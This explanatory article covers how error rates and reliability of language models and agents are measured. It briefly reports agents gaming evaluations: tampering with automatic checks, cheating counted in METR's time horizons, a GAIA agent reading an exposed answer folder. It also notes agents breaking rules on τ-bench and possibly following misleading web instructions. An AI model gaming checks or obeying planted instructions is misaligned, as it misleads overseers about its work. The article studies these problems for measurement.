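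A change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are nearly tied in probability. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. From there, the two runs continued different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how far such a change spreads. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests a second. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but in most answers almost none matched between the first difference and the second.

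Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), which runs many parallel threads, and every result was the same to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports the lab's view with experiments that gave identical results as long as the inputs, chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same.

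He's team therefore rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers on a smaller model.

In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, other people's requests can affect the result more directly. A sub-network may accept only a limited number of tokens at once, so a token's route can depend on what else is in the batch, as *DiFR* (2025) points out. Fixing the order of addition does not remove that dependence.

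### What the fix costs, and what it changes

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, have both adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. To isolate the effect of batching, the SGLang developers sent the same prompts 50 times in batches of varying size and make-up. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced just one. They also made random sampling repeatable by computing its random numbers from the seed, independently of the batch. They recommend the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as beta. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open model, built such kernels into both training and everyday use, and *DeepSeek-V4*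 (2026) reports minimal loss of speed.

Gond and colleagues object that deterministic kernels slow down every request on the server. In their test, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text the fast way, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and goes back to the last matching token whenever the two versions differ. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check.

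The choice of kernel normally depends on the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast kernels but makes the choice between them fixed. In the paper's measurements, each token takes about 1.1 times as long as usual with Detent, and the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM are 2.4 to 5.7 times slower than Detent. The gap was widest on overloaded servers. It was 2.0–2.3 times in the two cases reported with loads that each system could handle.

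The same team measured how server load affects test scores by giving Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K benchmark at temperature zero under three levels of load. The text of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy changed little, from 93.7% to 94.0%, because some answers became right and others became wrong. With only 1,319 problems, the confidence interval is about 1.3 points either way, which is wider than that change. A developer who only wants the error rate on a test of this size can therefore probably accept the variation, but someone who has to reconstruct why the model gave a particular customer a particular answer can't.

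Scores can vary more between runs when a test is short and the answers are long. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 competition problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups. On 500 easier problems, it was 1 point. The variation on AIME disappeared with FP32, a 32-bit number format that keeps about seven digits. Yuan and colleagues advise testers either to use FP32 for a single run at temperature zero or to average several runs at a higher temperature. Averaging seems better because it also reduces variation from causes that nobody has thought to fix.

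### The same recipe, trained again

Training usually starts from random values and presents examples in random order, so changing the random seed produces a different model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere.

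In the mail filter example, suppose that spam in the training mail nearly always comes from unknown senders and nearly always contains a suspicious link. A filter can reach a 2% error rate by relying on either clue, and the seed determines which one it learns. Both filters then perform equally well on test mail from the same source. If the company opens an office whose customers are all new, the filter that relies on the sender will block their mail, and the one that relies on links will let it through. Testing on more mail from the old source, however much, would not have revealed this difference. To find it, a tester has to train models with several seeds, confirm that their ordinary error rates agree, and compare them on other data.

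Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same model either. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which differences in how hardware and software ran the training made models vary about as much as a new seed did. The explanation based on parallel threads does apply here, because some training operations let each thread add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition can therefore change from run to run, even with identical inputs.

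Developers can now remove much of this variation. The SGLang team, working with the developers of the training program slime, trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from the rewards they earn. The two runs had identical learning curves. In such training, one program generates the answers and another recomputes their probabilities, and rounding can make the two sets of probabilities differ. Xin and colleagues tried a training recipe already known to fail in BF16. With the standard software, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 over 200 steps, while with kernels that made both programs agree exactly, it reached 0.84. Each version was run only once, but the results suggest that rounding alone can sometimes determine whether training works.

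Exactly repeatable training gives the developer the same model every time, which is convenient for debugging but leaves the underspecification in place. It also makes it easier to forget the many other models that training could have produced.

### A different harness or scoring rule

The harness is the software around a model in a test. It provides the model's prompts, tools and memory, sets its limits and scores the results. The harness matters most for agents, which take many steps and use tools, because it controls what the model sees at each step and when the model has to stop.

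*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, with the same model files, serving software and one-hour limit throughout. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma4-26B was right 49% of the time under the ZeroClaw harness and 77% under Codex. No harness was best for every model and task. The choice of harness usually affected how often a model delivered an answer more than it affected the quality of answers to questions the model answered under every harness.

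Comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which part makes the difference, so Wang and colleagues also built one with three parts that testers can turn off one at a time. These are the summarising of older history, the running plan and the full list of tools. Without the full list, the model has to search for its tools. Designers use this search to save space in the model's context, but in these tests it sometimes lowered accuracy or used more tokens.

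*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports a wider gap between two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same benchmark, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% (a 37.3% error rate) with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% (a 0.1% error rate) with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the Standard score for comparisons with other developers' models, but the other score may be more relevant to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features.

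Scoring rules can move an error rate without a single new run. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 70 honestly, passes 10 more by tampering with the automatic checks, and fails 20. Its error rate is 20% if cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure, and 22% if the tester drops those ten runs. METR, in its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave three different time horizons for the model, depending on how it counted cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.)

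Harnesses also contain mistakes. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports an audit of its own harness for GAIA, a benchmark whose questions often require web browsing. The agent could open a folder that held the right answers, and the names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was taking. In many cases it had gone straight to websites that host the answers. This access to the answers made the error rate too low. A missing piece of software had the opposite effect, because it made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. The researchers fixed both problems, along with a formula that had given a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results.

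An agent's environment may change even if the harness doesn't. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists randomness in the environment as a separate source of variation. For example, a website that an agent reads may change between runs. Testers can avoid this by giving every run the same saved copy.

### Another team, or another month

Data leakage is a common reason why another team can't reproduce a low error rate. Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model during training or testing. The open answer folder in Princeton's harness was one example. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also work on the Princeton tracker, have identified leakage as a cause of failed reproductions in sciences that use machine learning.

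Ordinary data handling can cause leakage. Suppose the mail filter's developer shuffles a year of mail and splits it at random into a training set and a test set. Of the 500 test messages, 200 are near-copies of newsletters in the training set, and the filter gets all of those right. Its 10 errors are all among the other 300, so its error rate on unfamiliar mail is 3.3% instead of 2%. A team that reruns the developer's code on the developer's data will get 2% again, and could earn the ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge. Only a team that collects fresh mail will notice the higher error rate. The simplest way to isolate the effect of leakage is to remove the near-copies and measure again, or to split the data so that each sender's mail is all on one side.

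Many teams use a model over the internet through a provider, which can replace the model, change its hidden instructions or move it to other hardware while keeping the same model name. *DiFR* notes that different providers of one open model may also use different software and chips. A second team, or the first team a month later, may therefore be testing something different without knowing it. Princeton's researchers advise repeating tests at regular intervals to catch deterioration that would otherwise go unnoticed.

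A team that runs a model on its own machines with batch-invariant kernels can save a few hundred prompts with their answers, then rerun the prompts and check for any difference. A single changed token proves that something has changed, but not that the model has become worse. With a provider's ordinary service, answers vary anyway, so the team has to compare how often each answer appears. If the 992-to-8 split over Feynman's birthplace became 900 to 100, chance would not explain it, but a change in the server's usual load might. To find out whether the error rate has risen, the team needs to repeat the full test and make a paired comparison with the old results.

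### Splitting the total

A test that varies several of these things at once, in a balanced plan, shows how much each contributes. Wang and colleagues write the average score of model *m* under harness *h* in run *s* as

$$y_{mhs}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhs}.$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the harness, γ whatever is special to that combination of model and harness, and ε the variation between runs. If every model runs under every harness equally often, the sums of squares of these parts add up exactly to the total:

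$$SS_T=SS_M+SS_H+SS_{MH}+SS_E.$$

A small invented case, with two runs for each combination, shows the arithmetic.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69%, 71% | 79%, 81% |
| Model B | 59%, 61% | 61%, 63% |

The two models average 75 and 61, each 7 points from the overall mean of 68, so the model effect is 7 points. The harness effect is 3 points, the combination effect 2 and the run effect 1. Squaring each effect and multiplying by the eight results gives sums of squares of 392 for the model, 72 for the harness, 32 for the combination and 8 for the run, a total of 504. The model therefore accounts for 78% of the variation, the harness for 14%, the combination for 6% and the run for under 2%. In the real study, the harness and the combination together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. That share is specific to the five models and five harnesses in the study.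 The harness would have accounted for more if the five models had been nearly equal in ability.

The same idea extends to the wording of prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of a right-or-wrong result *Y* by question *D*, prompt wording *P* and run *R*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[Y|D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}[Y|D,P])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y|D,P)\big].$$

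Testers need at least two runs for each wording to separate the prompt term from the variation between runs. With only one run per wording, the prompt term includes both, so it is an upper limit on the variation caused by wording.

The largest term for a single answer may not be the largest in the final score, because some terms shrink with averaging and others don't. Suppose a language model acts as judge and marks one answer to each of 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Let the variance between questions be 4, between runs 1, and between judges, some of whom are stricter than others, also 1. With *n* questions, *K* runs of each and *J* judges who mark everything, the variance of the average score is

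$$\frac{4}{n}+\frac{1}{nK}+\frac{1}{J}=\frac{4}{80}+\frac{1}{80}+1\approx 1.06.$$

In this invented example, the choice of judge accounts for 94% of the variance. Doubling the number of questions would barely reduce the total, whereas using five judges would cut it by three-quarters. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports the same pattern on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. Questions were the largest source of variance in the scores of single answers, but the judge accounted for over 94% of the variance in the benchmark score under the usual settings.

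*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes sources of variation by whether more testing reduces them. Within one test design, adding questions, prompt wordings and runs averages out the variation from each. The effects of the temperature, model and scoring method stay the same however long the test runs, so developers should either average over several designs or report how much the result changes between them. If the test plan omits some combinations of these factors, a mixed model such as the one in NIST AI 800-3 can still estimate how much each source contributes to the variation.

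Training is usually the hardest source of variation to measure, because training a large model again with a new seed takes far more compute than rerunning questions or swapping harnesses. A developer with only one trained model cannot estimate this variation, so the confidence interval around the model's score leaves it out.

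## How is repeatability scored, and how repeatable are current models?

Systems A and B from the first section both get 90% of tasks right, but only A fails the same tasks on every run. To tell such systems apart, testers run every task several times and report one of two probabilities, averaged over the tasks in the test. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* succeed. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

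pass@k suits users who can recognise a good answer when they get one. A programmer with automatic tests can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. pass^k suits systems where every attempt counts. If eight airline passengers make the same request, pass^8 is the chance that the agent handles all eight correctly. A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Picking at random from four options gives a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, with a pass^8 of almost zero.

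### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If *c* of *n* runs of a task succeed, and *n* is at least *k*, the estimates for that task are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{k}}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes in the formula for pass^k, and only failures in the formula for pass@k. If the runs are independent, any *k* of them are a fair trial of *k* runs, so both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repeated tests approaches the true value.

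Estimating pass^k by raising the measured success rate to the power *k* is a biased shortcut. Suppose a task has a 90% chance of success and the tester runs it ten times to estimate pass^8, whose true value is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The tester will see ten successes 35% of the time, nine 39% of the time and eight 19% of the time. The unbiased formula turns these results into estimates of 100%, 20% and 2%, which average 43% when weighted by frequency. The shortcut gives 100%, 43% and 17%, and its average over all possible results is 55%. The formula's estimate for a single task is very rough, but its errors cancel over many tasks, whereas the shortcut's estimates remain too high on average.

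An average success rate does not determine pass^k, as these three invented systems with the same 90% average show.

| Success rate by task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | nearly 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The 58% is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks have the same success rate and highest when each task either always succeeds or always fails. A system that averages 90% could therefore have a pass^8 anywhere between 43% and 90%. Narrowing that range requires the number of successes on each task.

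### Twelve scores for an agent

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to score how repeatable agents are, as part of a wider study of reliability. They divide reliability into four parts and give each part separate scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table's last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker, which averages results from two benchmarks.

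| Part | Score | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of one task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Similarity of the types of action in two runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Similarity of the sequence of actions in two runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
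| | Environment | Accuracy after changes of names and formats, relative to normal | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | One minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
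| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | One minus the average severity when it broke one | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

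The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra. Each model attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, the web-browsing benchmark from the previous section, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline customer. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier audit found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key.

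Every agent ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, so that most of the variation would come from causes such as server load. The researchers then changed the conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task five times. The researchers also simulated faults, such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with a probability of 20%. In another version of the test, the tools used different names and data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked for broken rules.

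### A consistency formula and its correction

The outcome score should be 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one on which it succeeds half the time. The preprint's formula divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. With four successes in five runs, the sample variance is 0.2 and the largest variance at a success rate of 0.8 is 0.16. The ratio is therefore 1.25 and the score is −0.25, which the researchers' code raised to 0. Every task with mixed results ended up with a score of 0 in this way, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

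Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The corrected score for a task with measured success rate *p̂* is

$$C=1-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{0.25}=(2\hat p-1)^2,$$

which gives 0.36 for four successes in five.

Princeton University attributes the error to the type of variance. The sample variance divides by *K* − 1 instead of the number of runs, *K*, which exaggerates the spread of pass-or-fail results. But dividing by *K* alone would still have given a score of 0 for every task with both passes and failures. The variance of pass-or-fail results depends only on the success rate, so the ratio would have been exactly 1. The correction works because it also changes the denominator to 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have. Working through one case by hand, such as four successes in five runs, would have exposed the problem before anyone scored a model.

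The same kind of check reveals a bias in the corrected formula. An agent that flips a coin on every run ought to score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. All five agree with probability 1/16, for a score of 1. A four-to-one split has probability 5/16 and scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split has probability 10/16 and scores 0.04. The average is 0.2. In general, if the true success rate is *p*,

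$$\mathbb{E}[C]=(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

Princeton's researchers chose this version because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed, not estimate a wider population. But most people who consult the score want to know what the agent will do next time. Replacing *C* with (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1) removes the bias, provided that negative values for single tasks are kept rather than rounded up to zero. With *K* = 5, the tracker's range for outcome consistency falls from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84. Adding 1 to a corrected score and halving the result gives the chance that two runs of the same task end the same way, which is about 72% for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent.

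### How the agents did

Consistency is easy to misread without the success rate. The weakest agent on the tracker succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the best, because it failed most tasks every time. The least consistent agent succeeded on 50.3%. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The difference may also be partly due to smaller models failing the same tasks every time. pass^k avoids this problem because consistent failure doesn't raise the score, and they report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

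The agents were more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order they took them. For example, a coding agent might search, open a file, edit it and run a test on one run, then search, edit, open and test on the next. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other means substituting two of the four steps, so the order scores 0.5. Whether this matters depends on the job. A company that has to audit or undo an agent's work will find a changing order harder to follow, even if the result is right each time.

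Resource use also varied, with a standard deviation of roughly 20% to 40% of the mean. These figures come from the tracker's resource scores, which range from 0.68 to 0.81. The score is *e*^(−*r*), where *r* is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean. Resource use was less predictable on GAIA's harder tasks, where the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took many more actions.

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These trends are more trustworthy than the rankings. An agent that succeeds on 20 of τ-bench's 26 tasks has a Wilson interval of 58% to 89% for its success rate, and running the same tasks five times does not remove the uncertainty from having so few tasks.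 The second to sixth agents on the tracker have overall scores between 0.84 and 0.86, so their order means very little.

Calibration improved more than any other part of predictability. The calibration score is one minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. That gap was 7 percentage points for the best-calibrated agent and 64 for the worst, which had 16.7% accuracy and so must have been heavily overconfident. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54. Confidence ratings unrelated to success would score 0.5, so this agent's confidence was almost useless for deciding which tasks a person should check, despite its decent calibration score of 0.80.

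Princeton University's *Key Findings* describes the progress in calibration and safety as evidence that "intentional optimization works". The paper's claim is more cautious, because nobody outside the companies can see whether they trained for either. Errors in the answer key can also affect calibration scores. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 τ-bench tasks with the 26 that have correct answer keys, nearly every agent was better calibrated on the 26. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key marks its solution wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, as expected, since an agent looks perfectly consistent when a bad key marks every run wrong.

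Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The harm score covers only tasks with a violation, and weights minor violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and severe ones at 1. Many agents on the tracker score a little under 0.5, so their violations were on average about medium in severity.

### The same request in other words

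Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, and many of their scores for both were at or near 1. They did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The agent with the best overall reliability had a prompt score of 0.84, so it lost about a sixth of its successes. The lowest prompt score was 0.76, for an agent whose accuracy would fall from 52.8% to roughly 40%.

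These robustness scores don't cover attacks, because Rabanser and colleagues studied only natural variation and accidental faults. An agent that recovers from a broken web page may still follow instructions on a page written to mislead it.

The prompt score is biased downward because its ratio is capped at 1. Even if rewording the prompt makes no real difference, random variation will lower the measured accuracy about as often as it raises it, but only the decreases affect the score. This bias probably explains little of the result, since the fault and environment scores have the same cap and are usually higher.

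A ratio of averages can also hide sensitivity to wording. If changing the instructions makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, its prompt score is still a perfect 1. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) avoids this by classifying each question as "reliable" if the model answers every wording correctly, "brittle" if it answers only some correctly, and "absent" if it answers none correctly. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are reliable, 30 are brittle with half their wordings answered correctly, and 10 are absent. Average accuracy is 75%, but it would be 60% with the worst wording of each question and 90% with the best. These limits are analogous to pass^k and pass@k respectively, but cover different wordings instead of repeated runs.

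In that study, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the alternative wordings, and language models then checked that each had the same meaning as the original. The researchers kept only questions with at least five valid wordings, which left between 106 and 902 questions per benchmark, typically with seven to ten wordings each. Each extra wording is another chance to fail, so adding wordings can lower the share of reliable questions but never raise it. The shares for two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their questions have about the same number of wordings.

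Models usually answered each wording once, at temperature zero. Answers can still vary at that setting, so some questions may seem sensitive to wording when the answers changed by chance between runs. Repeating a sample of the wordings would distinguish chance variation from the effect of wording. Language models wrote the rewordings in both studies. Real customers leave out details and make spelling mistakes, so their wordings probably vary more than a model's polite paraphrases, and the measured losses may understate the losses in a public service.

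### Limits and objections

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their work. They used two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness might give different results. A language model judged safety and may have made mistakes. Other researchers could reasonably choose different scores or weights. Running at temperature zero may also have made the agents look more repeatable, because some need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy and would then vary more.

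They also answer two objections. One is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, so reliability needs no separate measurement. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. The objection has some force even below perfect accuracy, since raising the success rate on every task from 90% to 99% raises pass^8 from 43% to 92%. But a pass^8 of 99% would require a success rate of about 99.87% on every task, and the best agent on the tracker averages 80%.

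The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful, and an agent that tries different routes may get past obstacles that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any score that doesn't fit their purpose. That is reasonable, but it also means that a particular user can't choose an agent from the single overall score alone.

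### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models are consistent on easy questions, as they should be if capability were enough. It used 544 elementary prompts, in 136 families of four close variants of a seed prompt. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each prompt repeatedly, as a single question without tools, so that the results would reflect the model and not a harness.

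One wrong answer is enough to separate the best-case score from the worst-case score. If a model got a prompt right five times out of six, the formulas above would give an estimated pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%. Requiring correct answers across a whole family of variants is stricter still. Suppose a model always answers three variants correctly and gets the fourth right half the time. Its success rate on single answers is 87.5%, and it gets at least one variant right every time, but it gets all four right four times in a row only 6% of the time.

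The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the more lenient family measure. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, the stricter measure, which requires success across variants and repeated runs, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models. The models with the widest gaps could therefore solve nearly every family at least once but very few every time.

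These results count against the idea that capability alone will make models consistent, but they don't give the error rate on everyday questions, because the researchers selected the seed prompts for difficulty. Five models answered each candidate prompt four times, and a prompt could be kept only if at least one of those 20 answers was wrong. It also had to be simple, relatable and likely to shock people when a leading model failed. If every answer had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of candidates would meet the first condition by luck. But that condition still removes every question that all five models got right on all four attempts, and those may be most of the easy questions that people ask.

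The selection also complicates comparisons between models. The panel consisted of two of Google's Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5. Some prompts were chosen because one of these five models got them wrong, and no other models were used this way, so the panel's models may be at a slight disadvantage. Google's staff wrote the questions, ran the evaluation and published the scores, which rank Google's own models against OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Outsiders can check some of the work using a public sample of about a fifth of the prompts.

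Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on these than on text and symbols. The gap may therefore be smaller than the headline figure for a company that uses a model only for text, and larger for one that uses it to read photographs.

In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress on the test in the six months before its November 2026 release. Google is also asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding these would keep the test difficult but change the mix of questions, so a model's scores before and after would not be comparable.

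## What happens to error rates when the data change?

Suppose a developer tests a disease detector at a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it raises an alarm for nine in ten patients with the disease. Its specificity is 95%, so it raises a false alarm for one in twenty patients without it. A general practice then uses the detector for routine screening, where only 1% of patients have the disease. The table gives the results for 10,000 patients in each place.

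| | Clinic (10% ill) | General practice (1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Overall error rate | 5.5% | 5.05% |

The overall error rate has fallen slightly, but an alarm that used to be right two times in three is now wrong more than five times in six. If π is the prevalence (the share of patients who are ill), *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

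$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)},\qquad \text{error rate}=(1-s)\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi).$$

Only the prevalence, π, differs between the two places. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of 1% at the general practice, about a fifth of the real detector's, but it would miss every case.

A report on a detector therefore has to give sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of cases behind each, the alarm threshold, and the prevalence in the test data. Readers can then put their own prevalence into the formulas. This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, and they may not. Screening tends to find earlier and milder cases than a specialist clinic sees, and the detector may miss more of them.

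### Building the same test set twice

One way to measure the effect of a natural shift is to rebuild a familiar test set from scratch. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. The best ImageNet classifier's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, and the best CIFAR-10 classifier's rose from 1.6% to 4.5%.

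To find the cause, they split the difference into three parts. Let *L* be an error rate, *S* and *S*′ the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ the populations behind them:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

Error rates on the old and new test sets can differ because of years of tuning on the old set, a difference between the two populations, and chance in drawing the new sample. Chance is too small to explain the difference, because a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Tuning should have hurt the newest classifiers most, since they came after the most attempts on the old images, but in general they lost the least accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the populations differed and that the new images were slightly harder. The newer classifiers' smaller losses are good evidence against tuning as the cause but not proof,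 because a newer classifier could be overfitted to the old images and still cope better with new ones.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the extra difficulty to how Recht and colleagues matched new images to old ones. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten people whether each candidate image fitted its label, then chose new images whose acceptance rates matched those of the old ones. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the true rate, so an image that eight out of ten people accept may be one that 70% of all people would accept, or one that 90% would. Unfiltered photos from the image site Flickr include more images that fewer people would accept than the old ImageNet photos, which had already passed one round of filtering. When a new image and an old one had the same measured rate, the new one therefore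 had a lower true rate on average and was usually harder to classify.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which the new set is a mixture of ImageNet-like images and unfiltered ones. With their example settings, ten answers per image would make the set 71% ImageNet-like and 29% unfiltered. They then collected 40 answers per image. The average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although in the first measurement the rate had been 2 points higher for the new ones. After correcting for this, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point fall in accuracy.

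The classifiers did make more mistakes on the new images, but most of the increase came from noise in one filter, even though the researchers had tried hard to keep everything the same. Few companies take that much care to match their test data to their customers' data, so error rates in testing and actual use are likely to differ by several percentage points.

### New hospitals

Larger shifts occur when a system moves to a new place. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten data sets with shifts such as wildlife cameras in new locations and satellite images from later years. A classifier trained to find tumours on tissue slides had an error rate of about 7% at the hospitals that had supplied its training data and about 30% at a hospital that had not.

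The best-known case in medicine is a model from Epic, a US hospital-records software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Epic's documents gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

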